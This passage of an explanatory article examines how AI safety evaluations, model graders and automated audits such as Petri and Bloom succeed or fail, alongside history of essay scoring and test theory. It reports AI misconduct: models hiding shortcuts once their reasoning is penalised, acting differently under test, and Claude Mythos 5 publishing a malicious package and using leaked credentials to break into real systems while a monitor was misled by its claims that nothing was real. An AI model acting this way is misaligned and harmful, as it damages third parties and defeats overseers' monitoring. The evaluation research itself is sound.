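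Prediction also fails if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by instructing models to be extremely cautious, either on every question or only on certain ones. Under the fitted curves, a model is unlikely to fail easy questions but pass hard ones. A check for such patterns caught at least 90% of the selectively cautious runs, while wrongly flagging 10% of normal models. It caught only 35% of the runs with caution throughout, because a model that is always cautious looks like an ordinary strict one. Comparing models with their own earlier results caught most of the rest. A model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch than these models, which were following an instruction.

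### Training against the benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tests what happens when someone deliberately raises a score, which correlations between existing models can't show. It covers ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, received the scores and tried again. The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on but never saw the test questions.

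There were three to five benchmarks for each failure. The researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which counts as zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 0% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 53% but scores zero here. Strength on one benchmark therefore can't hide weakness on another, as it could in Messick's algebra test.

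The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never worked on. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also appeared in nearly all the tests with Petri, an automated audit in which one model probes another in conversation.

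The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favoured the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods had been equally good, luck alone would have put the top score about 2.6 standard errors above its true value. Anthropic's most striking figures, that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%, compare the agents with the average human idea. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

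### How far the gains travelled

The held-out benchmarks were fairly close to the ones used in training. The researchers required each to test the same mechanism in a different setting. For deception, they wanted another test of lying under pressure. They considered lying on instruction a separate problem that the same fix might not solve. For power seeking, the held-out test was a set of unseen games from the same collection as the training games.

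The Petri audits also targeted the same mechanisms, and a Claude model both ran the conversations and graded them. The results are good evidence that the agents had not just taught models to handle one test format. But the improvement carried over from some automatic scores to others, and no person judged the trained models in ordinary use.

The choice of failures also limits the result. The researchers chose failures that were widely studied and plausible in a deployed model. They worked on this kind of problem partly because many such failures already had public benchmarks. They note that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and so no score for the agents to improve. They also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive later training on other tasks.

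A separate experiment with a much larger model provided weaker evidence of transfer. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But this time Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

### When the agents had only one benchmark

Whether gains carried over to other benchmarks depended on training against several at once. When a team worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse.

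The researchers repeated this with three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. The typical agent closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench. But a team's winning method changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on refusal benchmarks that the team had not worked on.

Across existing models, HarmBench scores predict SORRY-Bench scores very well (the correlation is 0.89), yet training on HarmBench alone barely improved the other refusal benchmarks in this experiment. The correlation and the training result come from studies that used different models and partly different benchmarks, but the two-facet model predicts this pattern.

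A model could easily raise its score by refusing nearly everything. On HarmBench, methods the researchers rejected for causing too many refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, the trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers caught this because they also measured excessive refusals.

They also looked at whether better benchmark scores kept bringing better audit results. For two failures, they ranked the methods that had improved every benchmark and passed the capability checks, then audited four of them. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

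| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Beyond that point, the benchmarks may no longer have been a useful guide, or the small models may have been about as safe as they could get. Four methods per failure are also too few to rule out continued slow gains. The lowest-ranked deception method is a clearer warning about relying on the benchmarks, since it improved scores on every one and still left the model worse than no training did.

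Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed this check because each drop was within the margin of error, and only a larger decline could have been detected.

### Safety or general capability?

An older objection is that safety scores mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one.

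Later work has weakened this objection. MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Ren and others, is designed to separate lying from being wrong, and the automated researchers used it to measure deception. PropensityBench found that capability and safety were largely decoupled. General capability also cannot be raising all eight of the scores that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, because some of them fall as others rise.

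The automated researchers provide more direct evidence, because they raised safety scores without a general rise in capability. Mathematics scores fell for three of the ten failures, and instruction-following scores fell for all ten. Ren's objection may still apply to particular benchmarks, but it doesn't explain these safety gains.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can score this reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The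 share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen roughly fourfold, from about 11 to about 46. Someone who tracked only the wording of the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

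In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions, though this compares only two runs. Before the penalty, the model's reasoning mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, which made it a fairly good guide to them, but training against that signal made it much less useful.

### The recklessness that audits missed

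In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

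Earlier evaluations had found milder versions of the same recklessness. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation after describing it as unethical. Anthropic had reported both, but nothing in its pre-release audits pointed to behaviour as severe as the incidents. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise with conflicting evidence about whether the setting was real and no intended solution within the exercise's limits.

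Anthropic's later experiments suggest that short tests could have been falsely reassuring. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions, though the two figures aren't exactly comparable because the model wasn't asked for a judgement during the incident. In another experiment, researchers replayed parts of the incident and reminded the model to stay within the task's limits. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

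The incidents also cast doubt on how Anthropic had interpreted a small difference in scores. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable, and now considers the decision a mistake. On a later test for biased reasoning, the released version averaged about 4.1 on a ten-point scale where lower is better, while a version trained with more such exercises averaged about 2.8.

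Anthropic has since built simulations of the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. It is uncertain how well these rates predict behaviour on the real internet. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of its surroundings as fake, which was true of the simulation.

A second simulation tested whether models would try to escape from a restricted computing environment. Mythos 5.1 never tried, despite its 33% rate of harmful actions in the first simulation. Across the eight models Anthropic tested, the correlation between the rates of harmful actions and escape attempts is only about 0.2, calculated from Anthropic's published figures. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but neither simulation looks like a good substitute for the other.

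Anthropic's audits already used simulated conversations and model graders, so these failures can't be blamed simply on answer keys. The audits missed the problem because they didn't include a situation that would have exposed it. Automatic grading did cause a problem in one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the model's reasoning, which contained repeated claims that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

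### When a score stops predicting

A narrow score is most useful for comparing models that nobody has trained or selected to do well on it, and for predicting behaviour close to what it tests. Training against several varied benchmarks can also improve similar behaviour in new settings. A score's predictions become unreliable when raising the score is easier than fixing the behaviour, for example by refusing harmless requests or by no longer mentioning a shortcut the model still takes.

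Progress in AI capabilities also seems to depend on what developers train for. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but not on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks that a program can also score. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under those conditions. It had only about a year of earlier results for comparison, so it could have missed an acceleration.

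If that explanation is right, getting better at some checkable tasks doesn't necessarily make a model better at others. Epoch AI did not measure tasks that are harder to check. A developer who trains a model against honesty benchmarks has even less reason to assume that the model has become more willing to volunteer bad news. To find out, the developer would need to test for that behaviour with a measure that was not used to train the model or to choose which version to release.

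## Can model graders measure what answer keys cannot?

No answer key can show whether a model volunteered bad news, so a grader has to read the conversation. A model grader can read thousands of conversations overnight and score them for almost any quality someone can describe. Programs that marked school essays once seemed similarly promising, and their scores agreed well with teachers' scores until writers set out to fool them.

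### From rubric to score

Anyone using a model grader has to write a rubric, decide what evidence to show the grader, collect its scores and compare them with human labels. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) did all four in *Trace2Eval*, grading software that coding agents had written for 129 real requests. Experts chose 11 qualities and described what would earn a 0, 1 or 2 on each. The grader could judge seven from the source code. For the other four, including whether the interface worked, it also needed evidence from running the program. Two people scored the work separately, and a third read their scores and reasons before setting the final human label.

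At first the grader's scores did not match the human scores well enough. Shi and colleagues kept the human scores fixed and repeatedly rewrote the grader's instructions until, on several of the 11 qualities, it agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. The total score doesn't show which qualities the grader still judges badly.

Writing a rubric also means deciding what counts as good behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) built a test for models that become broadly misaligned after training on something narrow, such as insecure code. They wrote a separate rubric for each of eight behaviours. A refusal counts as good behaviour when the request is dangerous, but the sycophancy and deception scores exclude refusals because a refusal contains no answer to check. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved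 in different ways, which a single question about "misalignment" would have hidden.

A grader can find only the faults that show in the evidence it is given. In some of the sycophancy items, the user questions an earlier answer and asks whether the model is sure. Graders that saw only this challenge could mistake a sensible short reply for nonsense, until Domingues and colleagues gave them the original question as well.

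Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much graders' performance depends on having the sources an assistant used. In one example, an assistant looked up the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that its sources didn't give one. A grader given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the sources, it pointed out that one of them listed a price per square foot. On a large set of similar cases, three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources, where 0.5 is chance. With the sources, the same three scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for missing sources.

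The researchers work for an AI company, Hosho, and most of the precise predictions they wrote down in advance failed, but the basic comparison is simple enough to remain credible. They also found that extra evidence can make grading worse. When a grader of news summaries was given a correct reference summary beside the article, it lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. Similarly, Anthropic's monitor of Mythos 5 flagged far fewer harmful actions when it was shown the model's own claims that nothing was real.

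### What happened with essays

Ellis Page proposed marking essays by machine in *The Imminence of Grading Essays by Computer* (1966). He distinguished "trins", the intrinsic qualities a teacher cares about, such as fluency, from "proxes", measurable features that tend to accompany them, such as essay length. His program measured the proxes and weighted them to predict human marks. Its marks agreed with a teacher's about as well as another teacher's did, but it could not tell whether an essay made sense.

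A stand-in for a quality works as long as the two rise and fall together, just as a test of one facet of honesty can predict another until someone trains on it. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) tried to break this connection. They told writing experts how e-rater, Educational Testing Service's essay-marking program, worked, and invited them to write essays that it would score too high or too low. Two trained readers marked the same essays. The experts were better at getting e-rater to score essays too high than too low. One expert wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times and got e-rater's top score.

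In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a generator that turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. Commercial grading software gave one of its essays, about privacy, 5.4 out of 6.

Testing organisations kept using the programs but limited their role in important exams. For the GRE, a trained reader and e-rater both score each essay, and a second reader scores it if they disagree. Texas began relying more on its marking program in 2024, when it started sending only about a quarter of the written answers in its state tests to people.

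Randy Bennett and Isaac Bejar raised a different objection in *Validity and Automated Scoring* (1998), where they argued that nobody can validate a scoring program apart from the rest of the test. A test also includes a definition of the construct, a set of tasks, an interface and a way of reporting results, and a choice about one of these affects the others. Even if a program agreed perfectly with human readers about answers to a badly chosen question, its scores would measure the construct poorly. The human marks used for comparison may also be wrong.

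### Audits in which a model also sets the task

Their objection applies even more strongly to automated audits, because a model both creates the situations and scores what happens. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains that an audit begins with a "seed", a short description of a situation to explore, such as a user whose manic plans the tested model might encourage. An auditor model invents the user, writes the background instructions, simulates any tools and talks with the tested model for up to 30 turns, sometimes going back to try another approach. A judge model then reads the conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, citing specific messages as evidence.

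Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

Petri tests for many kinds of misbehaviour, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour in depth. A model uses a description of the behaviour to generate varied scenarios that might provoke it, then plays them out with the tested model. A judge scores each conversation. The researchers needed only a few days to build tests of four behaviours, including self-preservation, and run them on 16 models.

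In the first of two checks on Bloom, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations by hand and had 11 models score them. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are good results, but the researchers had refined the judge's instructions using mistakes those two models made. The conversations also covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each, which is far too few to show how often the judge misses any one behaviour.

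The other check needed no human labels. The researchers instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, hid the instructions from the judge, and compared these models with ordinary ones. Bloom separated the two for nine behaviours. The tenth was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed was just as common in the ordinary model. Because the researchers knew which models had the instructions, they could test the whole procedure, including the scenarios. However, a tendency that comes from explicit instructions may be much easier to see than one learned in training.

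Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a broader comparison. Two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every tested model, and judge models from three companies scored all 362 conversations per tested model. Using several judges reduces the influence of any one company's model. But the report does not compare the judges' scores with human labels, and all three judges can miss the same problems.

Several results show why a good judge isn't enough. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, some models scored as less prone to taking drastic action without being asked. Judging by the transcripts, they seemed to have overlooked the opportunity, which now came later and among mundane details. In Bloom, using GPT-5 to play out the scenarios nearly hid one of the planted behaviours, excessive enthusiasm. With the same judge throughout, the altered and ordinary models' scores differed by 1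 point when GPT-5 played out the scenarios, compared with about 6 points when other models did.

Even the length of an audit can affect which model looks more concerning. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare ways of filtering training data. After 30 turns, a model trained on data filtered by the paper's own method looked slightly less concerning than one trained on unfiltered data, but after ten turns it looked slightly more concerning. Both differences were about 0.05 on a ten-point scale and could be noise, so such small gaps in audit scores are weak evidence of a difference between models.

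### Subtler stand-ins

A modern grader would notice a paragraph repeated 37 times, but it may still rely on proxies that are harder to spot. For *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), three researchers labelled 50 replies to difficult requests without knowing which model had written them. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.95, while the grader's agreement with the majority was 0.71. Caveats usually accompany proper caution, but the grader tended to reward replies that added caveats and then gave a definite answer, when the researchers thought the model should have asked for clarification or declined to answer.

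Graders of AI agents can make similar mistakes. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that graders missed some cheating because the user in the record seemed satisfied or the agent sounded self-aware. They also dismissed deliberately degraded code as just poor engineering.

Some graders apply their default standards instead of the rubric. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested whether safety graders would follow an unusual policy, such as one that treats alcohol as unsafe. The graders mostly kept applying their default standards of safety. A grader may therefore not apply a more demanding definition of honesty even if evaluators write one.

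The wording of a grader's instructions also affects scores, though less predictably. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of a grader's instructions and found that wording alone changed the measured rate of harmful replies by up to 24.2 percentage points. A developer who changed the instructions between two releases could mistake the resulting change in scores for progress.

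Graders also differ in which error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, three of four graders missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies, while the fourth, ChatGPT, did the reverse. Another of the graders, Fanar, had a safety filter that often blocked it from judging the bad replies. If an evaluator drops the unscored replies, the tested model looks better because its worst replies are missing.

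Model graders are especially unreliable on ambiguous cases and long records. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, the grader agreed less closely with people on requests where it was unclear what anyone could know. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), graders agreed closely with people about whether a coding agent had read certain files or used too many resources. They did much worse at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking everything it did.

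People don't always agree with each other either. Some disagreements between Bloom's judge and its human labeller were over borderline behaviour that reasonable readers could interpret differently. Refining a rubric until people agree, as Shi and colleagues did, makes a grader easier to check. But it could also narrow what the evaluation measures, if the team gets agreement by removing the part people disagree about.

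An opponent can exploit a grader's errors, as the writing experts exploited e-rater's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited graders on 6,442 human-labelled samples from tests in which attackers try to get round a model's safeguards. On average, the graders did little better than chance. One popular attack tries many variations of a harmful request and keeps any that the grader marks as successful. Some of these successes are grader mistakes, and trying more variations finds more of them. Training a model against a grader could select for the grader's mistakes in the same way.

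### High agreement, few detections

Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations contain a misleading omission. A grader finds six of them and wrongly flags ten other conversations. It misses 14 of the 20 omissions but still agrees with the human labels on 97.6% of conversations, slightly less than the 98% agreement a grader would reach by flagging nothing.

Sensitivity and specificity are more informative than overall agreement. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the grader flags, here 6 out of 20, or 0.30. Specificity is the share of clean conversations that it does not flag, here 970 out of 980, or about 0.99. When a behaviour is rare, overall agreement mostly reflects specificity.

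In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automatic check on their own company's product, an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People who read one batch of transcripts in full identified nine recurring faults, of which the check had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the check caught none.

The model grader had flagged many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 later conversations, and 114 of these notes described faults in the customer's basket or in how the agent confirmed an order. But the rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so the grader marked 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. Its scores could not block a release anyway, because the release check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or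 broke a fixed rule.

This example covers only one product, and the zero reflects the system around the grader more than the grader itself. It is still a clear case of a model assessing less than it could have. Half of the 30 recurring faults that people eventually found were in categories missing from the rubric.

### Correcting the count

If evaluators know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate how common a behaviour really is. Some of the flagged conversations are real cases and some are false alarms:

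flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Imagine that a grader flags 6% of a model's conversations for sycophancy, with a specificity of 0.97. If its sensitivity is 0.80, the true rate is 0.03/0.77, or 3.9%. If its sensitivity is 0.30, the true rate is 0.03/0.27, or 11.1%. Here is what that means for 10,000 conversations:

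| | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic conversations | 390 | 1,111 |
| Caught | 312 | 333 |
| Missed | 78 | 778 |
| False alarms | 288 | 267 |
| Total flagged | 600 | 600 |

The two columns could describe the same grader scoring two different models. The grader usually detects the first model's crude flattery but usually misses it when the second model quietly drops its objections. The two models have identical raw scores, but the second is sycophantic nearly three times as often as the first.

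Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends comparing Petri audit scores between runs instead of relying on the absolute numbers, because judges are more consistent within a rubric than across rubrics. Comparing scores removes errors that affect every model equally, but it can mislead when one model's misbehaviour is harder to detect than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against assuming equal error rates when correcting for judge errors, and says that anyone using one model's error rates for another has to justify it.

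To estimate sensitivity and specificity, evaluators can draw a random sample of conversations and have people label them without seeing the grader's scores. The sample has to include conversations that the grader passed. When Anthropic launched Petri, it said the tool surfaced the most concerning transcripts for human review. Reviewing those transcripts is an efficient way to find real problems and false alarms, but it doesn't show what the model judges missed.

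Measuring a grader's sensitivity takes many human labels when the behaviour is rare. With a true rate of 3.9%, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 39 real cases, which would narrow a sensitivity of 0.80 only to between roughly 0.65 and 0.89. The 1,000 human labels would also estimate the true rate directly, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 points by Lee and colleagues' formula for the corrected estimate from 10,000 graded conversations. In this example, the correction is worthwhile only if the evaluator can reuse the same error rates in later tests, which is the assumption that needs justifying.

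When a behaviour is very rare, false alarms can also outnumber real detections. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 is a real violation, a grader that wrongly flags one clean item in 1,000 will produce about as many false alarms as real detections. The paper also warns that error rates measured on a sample chosen for convenience may be wrong for the full set. For example, a sample full of obvious violations would make the grader look more sensitive than it is.

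In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a grader decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. Correcting for these error rates lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2% and a raw rate of 8% to about 6%. The paper's main conclusions held with or without the correction.

The formula fails when a grader is too weak. *BenchShield* (2026) tested whether a model could detect cheating in 40 agent runs from the task, the agent's record and the outcome alone. The model missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to only 0.725, so the formula's denominator is negative and a higher flagged rate would imply less cheating. The correction can't make up for evidence the grader lacks. It also doesn't help Zhang and colleagues, because a check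 that flags nothing gives the same zero whether faults are rare or common.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within agreed limits, uses the correction sparingly. A program first counts the violations it can verify, and a grader reviews only the remaining runs. The paper reports the verified count as a minimum, the combined count as the main estimate, and the corrected figure as a check on how much the grader's errors might matter.

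### When people miss it too

Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 conversations are misleading, but human labellers notice only 500 of them. The grader flags 400 of those 500, and it flags 3% of the other 9,500 conversations, whether or not they are misleading. Compared with the human labels, its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.97. It flags 6.85% of all conversations, and the correction turns this into exactly 5%, which is the rate the labellers would have reported but only half the true rate of 10%.

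A better grader doesn't help. If it also catches 300 of the 500 cases that people missed, those count as false alarms in the comparison, so its measured specificity falls to 0.94. Its raw rate of 9.7% is close to the true rate, but the correction lowers it back to 5%.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the most important judgements in alignment have this problem. It calls a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, people make systematic errors, so asking more people doesn't help. One example is deciding what honesty test results imply about a system too dangerous to test in the situations that matter. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

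One concern is a plan to have AI agents do most alignment research, including assessing whether the next, stronger system is safe. The plan could fail even if the agents aren't hostile. People train the agents by approving or rejecting their work, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, and reviewers may not know to look for them. Copies of the same model are likely to share errors, so ten reassuring studies may provide little more evidence than one. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the mistake, but here the first clear sign could be a misaligned system that people have already released.

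If developers tune a model grader to match human labels, it will likewise learn to overlook what the labellers overlook. Developers cannot detect this from the grader's rate of agreement with the labels, which may even improve.

How much of alignment grading has this problem is an open question, and Bowkis and colleagues argue mostly from principle. They accept that people can still catch many of the mistakes current models make. If an agent claims to have run a test that it never ran, a careful reader can tell from the log. It is much harder to judge whether a model's advice over several months made someone too dependent on it, and experienced readers might all make the same mistake.

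Graders can also be checked against facts other than human labels. People came to trust thermometers over touch because the readings fitted other facts better, and they could come to trust a grader in the same way. Researchers can create such facts by planting behaviours, because they then know the answer without having to recognise it in the transcript. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on tasks that are hard for most people but easy for a specialist, whose answer can serve as the truth. They also consider training agents on easier tasks and hoping the skill carries over, or breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can check, but think both approaches still have serious unsolved problems.

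### What graders leave unmeasured

Model graders help most with thin scoring. They make it easy to rescore saved transcripts, so a misleading summary can be marked down even when the software works, provided the rubric covers the summary and the grader is given the log. Programmatic checks are still useful alongside model graders. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating by coding agents, found different weaknesses in model graders and hidden software tests, and suggests running the tests first to save on model grading.

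Model graders only partly solve the problem of altering a behaviour in order to measure it. Evaluators no longer have to turn a conversation into a multiple-choice question to make it affordable to score, and in an audit they can let a model act instead of asking it what it would do. But the simulated setting can also change the behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's two changes to Petri reduced signs of this recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, so many signs remained.

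Model graders help least with omission, the kind of narrowing in which an evaluation leaves out a facet entirely. They make a new facet easy to test, and Bloom can produce the scenarios, but only after someone notices that the facet is missing. Anthropic added 70 seeds in January 2026, including situations in which several agents might collude, but the later break-ins by Mythos 5 still involved a combination of circumstances that the audits had not covered.

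With model graders, evaluations are largely limited by what a model can recognise rather than by what an answer key can score. This limit is much wider and should keep moving as models improve, but it is harder to see. Nobody can write an answer key for misleading emphasis, so an evaluator who relies on keys at least knows that it is unmeasured. A grader will return a score for misleading emphasis whether or not it can detect any. Unless the evaluator has measured how well the grader detects this fault, they can't tell a model that avoids it from one that misleads too subtly for the grader to detect.

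## What do performance assessments and human judges add, and at what cost?

To learn whether a model grader notices misleading emphasis, an evaluator needs people to read the same conversations, and those conversations must be realistic enough to contain some. Several American states took a similar step around 1990, when they wanted more than multiple-choice tests could offer and asked pupils to run experiments, explain their mathematics in writing or keep folders of their work. In such performance assessments, examinees carry out a realistic task and someone judges the work itself. Markers largely agreed on the science experiments, despite early worries that they wouldn't, but the scores were still unreliable because pupils who did well on one task often did badly on the next.

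### What "authentic" promises

*Complex, Performance-Based Assessment* (Linn, Baker and Dunbar, 1991) argues that basing a test on real work does not guarantee that it is valid, though supporters of performance assessments, who called them authentic, often assumed it did. The paper calls for evidence on eight points: a test's consequences for teaching, its fairness, whether results carry over to other tasks, how complex the thinking is, the quality of the content, how much of the subject it covers, whether pupils find the work meaningful, and the cost.

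A geometry teacher in New York had won recognition for pupils' results on the state exam. The exam asked for proofs, which seem to test reasoning, but only twelve proofs could come up and the pupils had memorised them all. Making tests more realistic didn't automatically make them fairer either. When California added a practical section to its bar exam in 1984, the gap in pass rates between white and minority candidates did not shrink.

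Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, treats "authentic" and "direct" as claims that a tester must support. Calling a test "authentic" implies that it leaves out nothing important, and calling it "direct" implies that nothing irrelevant affects the score. A realistic task can fail on both counts. A model might never have a mistake to admit during an hour in a simulated office, so the test would not measure that facet of honesty. Realistic settings also contain many clues about what to do, and Messick warns that some are irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure. A model might behave well in the office only because an implausible email address revealed that it was being tested.

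### Splitting the error by source

Classical test theory puts all random error into a single term. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits that error by source. It treats a score as one sample from all the tasks, raters and occasions that the tester would have been equally happy to use.

Take an invented exam in which several raters can mark several tasks. The variance in scores has four parts:

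- 0.30 comes from lasting differences between examinees, which is what the tester wants to measure.
- 0.50 comes from examinee by task. Some people do well on one task and badly on another, beyond any difference in how hard the tasks are.
- 0.02 comes from examinee by rater, because a rater may particularly like one person's work.
- 0.18 is the remainder, including luck on the day.

With t tasks and r raters, each marking every task, the generalisability coefficient is

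0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50/t + 0.02/r + 0.18/(t × r))

Like a reliability, it runs from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Raters | Marks per examinee | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.83 |

Four marks give a coefficient of 0.35 if four raters mark one task, and 0.61 if one rater marks four tasks. Even with unlimited raters, the coefficient for a single task couldn't exceed 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, because averaging over raters doesn't reduce the error from the choice of task. Adding tasks therefore helps much more than adding raters here, although someone has to write the extra tasks and examinees have to complete them.

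This coefficient is for ranking people. When everyone does the same tasks, a hard set lowers all the scores without changing the ranking. But the difficulty matters to someone who needs to know the absolute level, as an evaluator deciding on a release usually does. If task difficulty also varies, with a variance of 0.20, that adds 0.20/t to the error. The coefficient then falls from 0.77 to 0.74 for ten tasks and one rater, and from 0.30 to 0.25 for one task.

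### Paper towels, mystery boxes and sow bugs

The invented figures are close to what researchers found. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed hands-on science and mathematics tasks for American schoolchildren. In one, pupils had to find out which of three paper towels held the most water. In another, they used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six sealed boxes. The paper also includes results from the Navy and the Marine Corps, where retired non-commissioned officers had watched people do parts of their jobs.

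| Examinees | Variance from examinee by task | Coefficient for one task and one rater | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pupils, science | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
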